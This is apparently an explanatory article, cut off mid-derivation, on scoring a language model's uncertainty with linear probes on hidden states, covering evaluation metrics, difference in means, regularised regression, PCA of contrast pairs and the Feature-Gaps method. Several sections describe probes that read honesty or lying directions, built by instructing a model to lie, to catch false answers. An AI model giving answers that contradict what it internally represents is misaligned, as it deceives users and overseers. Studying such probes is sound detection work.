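# Estimating a language model's uncertainty with linear probes fitted on few labelled examples

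## Hidden states, uncertainty and how an uncertainty score is judged

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a language model's answers a score that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. This is useful because language models write wrong answers in the same confident prose as right ones. A program can show the answers with low uncertainty scores and hold the others back or pass them to a person.

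Some methods compute the uncertainty score from the text of the answer or from the probabilities the model gave to its words. Others use the intermediate numbers the model computes while it writes, which carry information about whether the answer is likely to be right. A linear probe extracts this information by taking a weighted sum of those numbers. Its weights are fitted on answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong, sometimes only a few dozen of them.

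### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model used in several of the early experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a ten-token answer produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers.

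Most of those numbers mean little on their own. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature of the text, such as its sentiment or its truth, corresponds to a fixed direction, and the hidden state extends further in that direction the more strongly the text has the feature. The dot product of the hidden state and the direction measures how far. For example, with a toy hidden state of (2, −1, 3) and a direction of (0.5, 1, 0.5), multiplying position by position and adding the results gives 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. This is the activation of the feature. A second answer with an activation of −2 would express the feature much less.

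*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives a 2013 finding as a likely reason the hypothesis caught on: subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". A popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. The strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as straight directions, is false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that they represent some features this way, is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that they represent differently does not contradict it.

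Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to one model, one place in the network, one feature and one dataset. An experiment on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers first trained probes to separate black stones from white in a model trained on Othello moves, and these probes were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes trained to separate "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%, which showed that the information did have a linear form.

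The survey also reports that linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle layers, but existing theory covers only the last layer, and there is no settled explanation for the pattern. A model may not use a feature that a probe can read. Showing that it does requires changing the hidden state along the feature's direction and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

Directions also overlap. A model has to represent far more features than a hidden state has numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), networks do this by storing features along directions that are not at right angles. A dot product with one direction then picks up a little of the features stored along overlapping directions, so an uncertainty score meant to track correctness may drift with the topic or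 the length of the answer.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way a model that only predicts text could develop a direction for truth. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model predicts later tokens better if it separates the two. They trained a one-layer model, small enough to analyse completely, on data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later separated true from false along a line. Experiments on full-size pretrained models fit this pattern, but the toy model shows only that this can happen, not that it is the main cause in practice.

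A linear probe turns such a reading into a score. Write $h$ for the hidden state, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant. The estimated probability that the answer is right is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the toy reading of 1.5 and $b = -0.5$, this gives $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The uncertainty score is $1 - p$, or simply the reading with its sign flipped, since both put the answers in the same order. Fitting changes only $w$ and $b$. The language model itself stays as it was.

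### Which uncertainty?

A model's uncertainty about an answer can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from something the model lacks, such as a fact or the ability to work out an answer. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question. The request "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert", an example from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), has many good answers, so even a model that could name all of them would spread its probability across camels, scorpions and lizards. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the answer. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) designed Feature-Gaps, a method that combines several directions into one score, explicitly to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, they argue that most earlier work was trying to estimate it too, without saying so.

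The two-way split is a bit crude for language, because a vague question counts as aleatoric even though the uncertainty disappears once the user clarifies. *Why Don't You Know?* separates gaps in knowledge, several valid answers and ambiguous questions, using 539 matched triplets with one question of each kind about the same thing. Across five models, all 16 uncertainty scores tested ranked answers worse when there was any source of uncertainty besides missing knowledge. Questions with several valid answers raised the scores and ambiguous questions lowered them, so a model could look sure of its answer to a question nobody could answer as written. None of the 16 scores came from a probe, and a probe fitted on correctness labels might behave differently.

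Two of those rival methods, perplexity and semantic entropy, will serve as baselines. Perplexity, as Bakman and colleagues compute it, is the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. Perplexity takes almost no extra compute, but it reacts to odd phrasing as well as to doubt about the fact. Semantic entropy removes much of that problem, but it requires generating several extra answers per question (five in the Feature-Gaps experiments) and deciding which of them agree. A probe requires neither step, because it reads hidden states that the model already computed while writing its answer. The few dot products it adds take negligible compute compared with generating even one token.

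A probe needs correctness labels, which are scarce. Each label applies to one answer by one model. To get it, somebody has to run the model, read its answer and compare that with a reference answer, which may use entirely different words. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, describe human annotation at scale as costly and use a second language model as the grader, which is now common practice. This helps less in fields where no reference answers exist, or where only a specialist could write them. The grading also has to be repeated for each new model, because a new model gives new answers and has its own hidden states.

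### Judging a score on six answers

Suppose a probe has scored six answers, and a grader has marked four of them right and two wrong.

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Stated probability of being right | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | right |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | wrong |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | right |
| E | 0.6 | 0.4 | right |
| F | 0.9 | 0.1 | wrong |

An uncertainty score can be judged on ranking, meaning whether it gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones, and on calibration, meaning whether its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A score can have good ranking or good calibration without the other.

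AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the uncertainty scores rank wrong answers above right ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Here the two wrong answers, C and F, and the four right ones, A, B, D and E, make eight pairs. F scores higher than all four right answers, and C scores higher than A and B but lower than D and E. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in six of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

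The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, measures ranking through its use. Discard the most uncertain answer, then the next, and at each step record the share of right answers among those that remain. Compare the resulting curve with what a perfect ordering and a random one would give:

| Answers discarded | This score | Perfect order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
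| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Sum | 4.88 | 5.47 | 4.00 |

The formula, in the form that *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) gives it, is

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{score}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Using the sums as areas, this comes to 0.88 / 1.47, or 0.60. Papers often multiply PRR by 100, which would give 60 here. A negative PRR means the score is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) points out that PRR also works where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries or translations, whereas AUROC needs each answer to be labelled right or wrong.

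Versions of PRR differ in how much of the curve they include. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* stops once half the answers have been discarded, on the grounds that hardly any real application could discard more. *Why Don't You Know?* stops at 75%. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) continues to 100%, so it has to define the quality of an empty set, which it sets to one. On the six answers above, stopping after three discards gives 0.22 / 0.80, or 0.27, less than half the earlier figure, because this score performs best late in the curve.

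An older version of PRR, from Malinin and Gales (2020), *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, replaces each discarded answer with a correct one instead of dropping it. With right-or-wrong labels, that version equals exactly 2 × AUROC − 1, here 0.50, so it adds no information to AUROC. The Feature-Gaps paper must use a different version, since it reports a PRR of 66.6 beside an AUROC of 78.0, and the older formula would give 56. PRR figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers share a convention, but figures within one paper can be compared. On the questions in *Why Don't You Know*, for instance, the average PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 with one valid answer to 0.429 with several.

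Calibration takes the stated probabilities at their word. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated score gives a 70% chance of being right, about 70% are right. Expected calibration error, ECE, sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. With three bins of two answers:

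- F and E have an average stated probability of 0.25, and half of them are right, a gap of 0.25.
- D and C average 0.65, and half are right, a gap of 0.15.
- B and A average 0.85, and both are right, a gap of 0.15.

The ECE is 0.55 / 3, or about 0.18, where 0 is perfect. This value also depends on how the answers are binned. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, while Srey and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. Ten equal-width bins would put each of the six answers in its own bin and raise the ECE to 0.35. The choice matters far less with thousands of answers, but small test sets inflate the ECE.

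Halving every stated probability doubles the three-bin ECE to 0.38 but leaves AUROC and PRR unchanged, because the order of the answers stays the same. Giving every answer the same probability, 0.67, lowers the ECE to zero, because four in six answers are right, but it also lowers the AUROC to 0.5, because the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration is necessary for deciding whether a particular answer is safe enough to act on, but not for choosing the worst tenth of answers to send to a reviewer.

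### Where correctness probes came from

Modern work on this begins with Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability of answering it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. A 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on grade-school word problems, and on unfamiliar tasks its probabilities were often badly off, mostly too low. Training adjusted the whole model along with the added output, so this was not yet a linear probe. The work showed that correctness can be predicted from inside the model, but the method had the same trouble with new tasks as later probes.

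In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) fitted a probe without using labels or changing the model. They fed the model each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", so that the two versions differed in their last word and in whether they were true. After subtracting the average effect of that word, they searched the hidden states for a direction that gave the two versions confident probabilities adding up to one. Across ten datasets this gave 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers. An ordinary probe fitted with labels on the same hidden states reached 83.7%. When the researchers filled one model's prompt with wrong answers, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the unlabelled probe's held steady. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) recounts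 critics' objection that the most prominent feature left after removing the "Yes"/"No" difference need not be knowledge.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (April 2023), Azaria and Mitchell gathered 6,084 statements on six topics, labelled true or false, and trained a small neural network to classify them from a language model's hidden states. They always tested it on a topic it had not seen in training. The network had three hidden layers, so it too was not linear. Its average accuracy on balanced test sets ranged from 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Accuracy also depended on which layer the hidden states came from. On one model, it averaged 71% with layer 20 of 32 and 64% with the last layer. Azaria and Mitchell also explained that a sentence's probability is a weak guide to its truth because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its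 words are.

Other researchers then found that these classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe that has learned truth should cope with negation, so the failure suggests these probes may have learned something else, such as which names belong together. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied this problem with cleaner data, including simple statements about cities and their negations. Negated statements are a good test because their most probable ending can make them false. For example, the most probable ending of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France". In a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, true and false separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they shared one direction. Marks and Tegmark interpreted this as larger models forming a more general representation of truth.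 They also tested the difference in means, a very simple direction that runs from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones. It classified statements about as well as more elaborate fits did, and intervening along it had more effect on the model's output.

Most of this work concerned statements that the model had not written itself. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) studied a model's own answers, using a linear classifier on the hidden states of the exact tokens that contain the answer. The classifier detected errors better than existing techniques, but it generalised only between tasks that require similar skills, which is some evidence against a single universal truth direction.

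Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, derived their directions from pairs of prompts. They ran a model on the same text under two opposing instructions, such as one to be honest and one to be dishonest, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They repeated this for several texts and took the direction along which the differences varied most. Between 5 and 128 texts were typically enough. The texts didn't need labels, although a few labelled examples helped to choose the layer and determine which end of the direction meant "true". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, choosing answers by a truthfulness direction raised the average accuracy of three Llama-2 chat models from 32% to between 57% and 61%.

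The same paper distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one asserts what it internally represents as true, even if that is mistaken. An honesty direction can therefore flag an answer that contradicts information the model has, but it may miss an error when the model internally represents the false answer as true.

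## Finding a direction from a small labelled set

Zou and colleagues derived their honesty and truthfulness directions from pairs of prompts. Using correctness labels is a more direct way to find a direction. Difference in means and regularised logistic regression both use the model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a line from contrast pairs without using correctness labels, but which way the direction points along that line has to be determined separately.

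### Difference in means

As with Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, the direction runs from the average hidden state of the wrong answers, at one layer, to that of the right ones:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and a grader had marked six answers:

| Answer | Hidden state | Label | Activation, difference in means | Probability of being right, logistic regression |
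|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | right | 3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | right | 5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | (7, 5) | right | 7 | 0.89 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | wrong | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | (2, 3) | wrong | 2 | 0.18 |
| 6 | (4, 5) | wrong | 4 | 0.29 |

The right answers average (5, 3) and the wrong ones (2, 3), so $w$ = (3, 0). Scaled to length 1, $w$ is (1, 0), so the activation is the first number of the hidden state. The activation ranks eight of the nine right-wrong pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.89. In the remaining pair, answer 6, which is wrong, scores higher than answer 1, which is right.

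To see where the mistake comes from, suppose the second number tracks answer length. Longer answers here also have a larger first number, whether or not they are right, so a long wrong answer can score higher than a short right one. Difference in means cannot correct for this because the right and wrong answers are equally long on average, so length gets a weight of zero.

A language model usually gives one answer per question, so its right and wrong answers belong to different questions. If the model happened to get most of the sports questions in a small labelled set right, a direction fitted to separate right from wrong answers would point partly towards sport. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question avoids this, but requires a source for the wrong answer, such as the options of a multiple-choice test.

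### Regularised logistic regression

Logistic regression fits the weights $w$ and constant $b$ of a linear probe, $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum is the cross-entropy. A right answer adds 0.11 to it if the probe gives a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives 0.1. The last term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

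Fitting the probe to the six answers with $\lambda$ = 1 gives $w$ = (1.01, −0.71) and $b$ = −1.40. The negative weight on the second number subtracts the effect of length. The probe now ranks the right answer above the wrong one in all nine pairs. The lowest score for a right answer is 0.71, and the highest for a wrong answer is 0.29.

Without the penalty, there would be no solution. The direction (1, −1) gives every right answer an activation of 2 and every wrong one −1, and once a direction separates the labels perfectly, scaling up its weights always reduces the cross-entropy. The weights would therefore grow without limit, and the probabilities would approach 0 and 1. The same usually happens with real hidden states, because 4,096 weights are enough to separate 50 answers perfectly even if their labels are random.

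Raising $\lambda$ to 10 shrinks the weights to (0.28, −0.08), which still rank all nine pairs correctly. At $\lambda$ = 100 they are (0.042, −0.002), and the probe makes the same mistake as difference in means. This is no accident. As the penalty grows, the solution approaches

$$w \approx \frac{n\,r(1-r)}{\lambda}\,\big(\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

for $n$ answers, of which a share $r$ is right. So difference in means is what remains of logistic regression under a very strong penalty, apart from the scale.

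Stopping the fit early can replace the penalty. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the first step of gradient descent from zero weights also points along the difference in means, and later steps add the corrections. Srey and colleagues train their linear probes for at most 100 passes over the data and use the AUROC on validation answers to decide when to stop early. Before training, they standardise each number in the hidden state by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation.

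In the toy example, logistic regression's extra flexibility helped because the pattern with length was built in. In a small real sample, it can just as easily correct for a pattern that arose by chance. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) fitted both methods to the same 50 multiple-choice questions per task. Across five models and two tasks, the two methods' accuracy at picking the right option differed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

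### PCA of contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two runs on the same item, such as one honest and one lying. Call their hidden states $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, and the difference $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$. The subtraction removes much of what the two runs share, such as the topic and the wording. PCA then looks for the line along which the differences vary most. In its ordinary form, it finds the vector $v$ of length 1 that maximises

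$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(v \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference. This $v$ is the first principal component.

Subtracting $\bar d$, or centring, is a standard part of PCA, and here it can be a serious mistake. Take four invented differences, honest minus lying:

(5, 0), (4, 3), (3, 0), (4, −3).

The first number is large and positive in all four differences, so the instruction moves the hidden state along the first axis. The average difference is (4, 0). Centring subtracts this average and leaves (1, 0), (0, 3), (−1, 0) and (0, −3). The squares of these values add up to 2 along the first axis and 18 along the second, so PCA returns (0, 1), which is at right angles to the average effect of the instruction.

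Without centring, the sums are 66 and 18, and PCA returns (1, 0). The general relation is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(v \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\big)^2 + (v \cdot \bar d)^2.$$

Ordinary PCA maximises only the first term on the right. The average effect of the contrast is in the second.

*Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, describes this happening in repeng, a software library that extracts such directions. The blogger had kept the positive prompt fixed and varied only the negative one, so centring removed the concept completely. At every layer, the result was exactly the first principal component of the negative prompts alone. Directions from two halves of the data had a stability of only about 0.1 to 0.4, against 0.98 for difference in means. The case is extreme because the positive prompt never changed. The post also reports that repeng used a randomised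 PCA algorithm without fixing its random seed. For weak concepts, identical inputs gave directions whose cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) fell to between 0.52 and 0.90 from run to run.

Zou and colleagues avoid the centring problem by flipping the sign of every second difference when they contrast two instructions. The example becomes

(5, 0), (−4, −3), (3, 0), (−4, 3).

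These differences average exactly (0, 0), so centring changes nothing and PCA returns (1, 0). With real data the average would only be close to zero, which is enough. For concepts such as truthfulness, the method pairs different statements at random, so the differences point both ways without being flipped. It also normalises each difference before PCA.

People who reuse the method can easily leave out the flip. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) describes the procedure as subtracting one hidden state of each pair from the other, centring the differences around their mean and applying PCA at each layer. Following those steps with every difference taken as honest minus lying would give (0, 1) in the example. A public adaptation of Zou and colleagues' code, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), also subtracts the mean of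 its input before the PCA, so the user has to supply differences that point both ways.

The sign of the result is arbitrary as well. PCA maximises a square, so $v$ and $−v$ are equally good solutions, and software may return either. Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the sign. In Floyed's version, the code counts how often the item labelled correct has the highest activation in its group and how often it has the lowest, and reverses the direction if the lowest is more common. For contrast pairs, the sign can also be chosen without labels, by making the activation of the average difference positive. This determines which end of the direction corresponds to "honest", but correctness labels are still needed to check whether right answers lie nearer that end.

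Even with correct centring and sign, the strongest variation that PCA finds may have little to do with the intended feature. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs could be much less accurate than the average, when the sampled examples shared a superficial feature that PCA picked up. With 50 science questions as the sample, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on TruthfulQA had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across 15 trials.

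### The three contrasts in Feature-Gaps

Feature-Gaps is designed for questions about a supplied text, the context. Suppose the context says that a museum moved from Lyon to Nantes in 2023, the question is where the museum is, and the model answers "Lyon", which was true when it was trained. The model may have relied on memory instead of the text, it may have misread the text, or it may have given an answer that contradicts information it has. Bakman and colleagues chose one feature for each of these failures:

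| Feature | One run | The other run |
|---|---|---|
| Context reliance | Instruction to look only at the context | Instruction to ignore the context and use its own knowledge |
| Context comprehension | Context with the true answer appended | Context alone |
| Honesty | Instruction to be honest and not to lie | Instruction to be a liar and give false information |

The model first answers each question under an ordinary prompt, always taking its most probable next token. Both runs of every contrast then reuse that answer. In the lying run, the model processes "Lyon" after an instruction to lie, rather than writing a lie itself. Because the answer tokens are identical in the two runs, any difference between their hidden states comes from the text before them.

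Once the directions are fixed, new answers do not need the contrast prompts.

For the comprehension contrast, the appended reference answer simulates a model that has already found the relevant information. But it matches the model's own answer if the model said "Nantes" and contradicts it if the model said "Lyon", so the size and direction of the difference may also depend on whether the model was right. The PCA's input would then contain information about correctness, even though the PCA uses no correctness labels.

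The equations in the Feature-Gaps paper (Bakman et al., ICLR 2026) subtract the two runs in a fixed order, with no sign flips, and then apply PCA to the differences. The paper does not specify whether the PCA centres its input or how the sign is set. Without centring, the honesty direction would mostly follow the average effect of the honesty instruction, whereas with centring it would follow how that effect varies between examples. This variation could still be informative, since an instruction to lie may affect right and wrong answers differently, but "honesty" would be a less apt name for the direction. The code was released with the paper, and anyone reimplementing the method should follow it on this point.

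### Where the labels enter

Feature-Gaps uses two kinds of human-supplied information, at different steps:

| Step | Reference answer | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| PCA for context reliance | no | no |
| PCA for honesty | no | no |
| PCA for context comprehension | yes | no |
| Choosing a layer for each feature | no | yes |
| Fitting the weights of the three features | no | yes |

Unlike a correctness label, a reference answer belongs to the question and serves every model.

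Feature-Gaps uses the correctness labels only to choose three layers and fit three weights, which is the main reason to expect it to work with few labels. Logistic regression on one layer of a model like Llama-2-7B has to fit 4,096 weights and a constant from those labels. The context-reliance and honesty directions could come from a much larger set of unlabelled questions, although Bakman and colleagues used the same labelled examples for every step (256 in the main experiments).

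### Choosing the layer and the token

A model with 32 layers yields 32 candidate directions per feature. Bakman and colleagues compute the activation of every labelled answer on each candidate, measure the PRR of those activations against the correctness labels, and keep the layer with the highest PRR.

If researchers use the same examples to find a direction in each of 32 layers and to choose the best layer, that layer's score tends to look better than it really is. With few labels, noise may determine which layer they choose. In one setting, Zou and colleagues used six TruthfulQA questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, both to find the direction and to choose the layer. The chosen layer gave the 13-billion-parameter model an accuracy of 54.2%, while the layer that did best on the test questions gave 64.2%. That gap exaggerates the loss, because the higher figure is partly due to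 luck on those questions. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 1.2 points.

Armstrong and colleagues chose their layers on separate validation questions. In all five models, the best layer was between 56% and 70% of the way through. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, difference in means picked the right option in 53.0% of science questions at 60% depth, 60.6% at 70% and 49.0% at 90%. They consider a depth of about 65 to 70% close to universal, but they tested nothing shallower than 60%, and the smallest Llama model did best on validation at that edge of the range. Fixing the layer in advance at around two thirds of the depth would save labels and is a sensible starting point for models of this size (1 to 8 billion parameters), though it is not an established rule.

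The choice of layer may matter less for a probe fitted directly on correctness labels. Srey and colleagues compared a linear probe on the last token of the last layer with one on the average over all answer tokens and all layers. Across several models and seven datasets, their mean AUROCs were 81.9 and 82.8 out of 100, respectively. The averaged probe was slightly better and didn't require choosing a layer.

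The last token of the answer is a natural choice for the probe because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. Armstrong and colleagues use this token, but it may be a full stop or an unimportant word at the end of a long sentence. Bakman and colleagues average the hidden states over all tokens of the answer. The average depends less on how the answer ends, but in a reply such as "The museum is now in Nantes", the first five words carry little information about whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues' probes avoided both problems by reading the exact answer tokens, here "Nantes", but this requires locating those tokens first.

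Zou and colleagues follow each answer with a prompt that ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and by default read the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The model did not compute this hidden state while answering, so the method needs an extra run for each answer. The prompt can also interfere with the reading. When Zou and colleagues inserted a remark suggesting a random level of truthfulness, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 53.9% to 37.9%. Reading a token inside the word "truthfulness" instead gave 52.4% without the remark and 51.8% with it. The advantage of reading tokens inside that word nearly disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model.

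Activations for new answers need to come from the same layer and follow the same token rule as those for the labelled answers, because a direction fitted on activations averaged over tokens may not work on last-token activations.

### Why the contrast matters

A direction can be very consistent across examples and still be useless for detecting errors. Armstrong and colleagues showed this with two ways of using a right answer. For each question they computed the hidden state $h$ at the last token with the right answer filled in, with each wrong option filled in, and with the answer left empty, and scaled every hidden state to length 1. They then averaged one of two differences over 50 questions:

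$$\text{right minus no answer:}\quad h(\text{right}) - h(\text{empty})$$

$$\text{right minus wrong:}\quad h(\text{right}) - \text{average of } h(\text{wrong})$$

The right-minus-wrong version is a difference in means in which every question supplies both a right and a wrong answer. To test the directions, Armstrong and colleagues used new questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test with four options per question, and picked the option with the highest activation along the direction being tested. The baseline picks the option with the highest probability per token under the model.

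| Model | Baseline | Right minus no answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

Guessing would give about 25%, so subtracting the empty answer produced a direction that was almost worthless in two of the three models. The reason is visible once the difference is split:

$$h(\text{right}) - h(\text{empty}) = \big[h(\text{right}) - h(\text{wrong})\big] + \big[h(\text{wrong}) - h(\text{empty})\big].$$

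The last bracket is the effect of having any answer at all. This effect is large, but right and wrong options share it, so it does not help tell them apart. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that this direction encodes "answer-ness" and not correctness.

They also computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each direction by dividing the length of the average difference by the typical spread of a single number in the differences. In all three models, the right-minus-no-answer direction had a higher ratio (27 to 49) than the right-minus-wrong direction (8 to 10), although it was much less accurate. Consistency across examples is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction measures correctness. Noise also accounts for part of the lower ratios. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers per hidden state, so averaging 50 purely random differences would give a ratio of at least $\sqrt{2048/50} \approx 6.4$, compared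 with 8.1 for its right-minus-wrong direction.

Layer 12 of the 16 in Llama-3.2-1B appeared to be an exception, because the two directions were almost identical there (cosine similarity 0.99) and both were fairly accurate. But the figures for that layer look unreliable. With the right-minus-wrong direction, picking the highest-scoring option was correct 53.2% of the time, and picking the lowest-scoring option was correct 54.0% of the time. These add up to more than 100%, which is impossible for one set of scores unless many options tied.

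Bakman and colleagues' own comparison also supports using a contrast. They replaced the Feature-Gaps directions with several alternatives and measured PRR (times 100) for three models on three datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, the results were:

| Source of the directions | Average PRR |
|---|---|
| Three random directions | 17 |
| PCA on ordinary runs, no contrast | 17 |
| PCA on the positive runs only, such as "be honest" | 36 |
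| PCA on the negative runs only, such as "be a liar" | 40 |
| Difference in means of right and wrong answers | 49 |
| Feature-Gaps | 57 |

PCA on ordinary runs did no better than random directions, presumably because ordinary answers vary most in features such as topic and length. Random directions still scored above zero, which suggests that some of the performance comes from the labelled steps that follow. The comparison is not entirely even, because Feature-Gaps combines three directions while difference in means and PCA on ordinary runs each supply only one. Difference in means still came within 8 points of Feature-Gaps on average, and beat it by 10 points on Mistral-7B with NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about long stories.

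## Combining several directions into one uncertainty score

Feature-Gaps uses three directions, each of which gives one activation per answer. Bakman and colleagues combine the three activations into a single uncertainty score with a weighted sum. They derive this sum from a general definition of uncertainty, using first an exact identity, then a proved inequality, and finally several assumptions.

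### Total uncertainty and its two parts

The definition concerns one token at a time. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to token $i$ as the next token, and $p^*_i$ the probability that an ideal model would give it, one that lacks no relevant knowledge or skill. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i$ splits it into two terms:

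$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i}_{\text{entropy (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{KL divergence (epistemic)}}$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Take again the museum that moved from Lyon to Nantes, and suppose that an answer could begin with only three tokens:

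| First token | Ideal model | Actual model |
|---|---|---|
| Nantes | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| In | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lyon | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The ideal model gives "Lyon" some probability because a correct answer could begin "Lyon until 2023, now Nantes". The total uncertainty is 1.794, of which 0.898 is entropy and 0.896 is KL divergence. Training cannot remove the entropy, because a correct answer can begin in several ways.

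The divergence can be positive even when the answer is right. If the ideal probabilities were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the model's were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence would be 0.37, though both would rank "Nantes" first. The definition also takes the tokens already written as given, so the divergence can be large on one token of a wrong answer and close to zero on the rest. For example, once the model has written "Lyon", both distributions may put nearly all their probability on a full stop.

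Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar measure for classification, but with the two distributions swapped, so that the aleatoric term is the entropy of the model's own probabilities. Bakman and colleagues object that poor training can inflate this term. Suppose a badly trained model spreads its probability evenly over three options when only one can be right. Its entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, and the swapped version counts this as uncertainty in the question. With the ideal distribution first, the entropy is 0 and the whole 1.10 is epistemic. This split seems better, but neither of its terms can be computed from the model alone, whereas the swapped version's aleatoric term can.

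### A perfectly prompted model in place of the truth

Since the ideal probabilities are unknown, Bakman and colleagues replace them with those of the same model under the best possible prompt. This is the token sequence $s^*$ that brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the ideal ones, on average over all inputs $x$:

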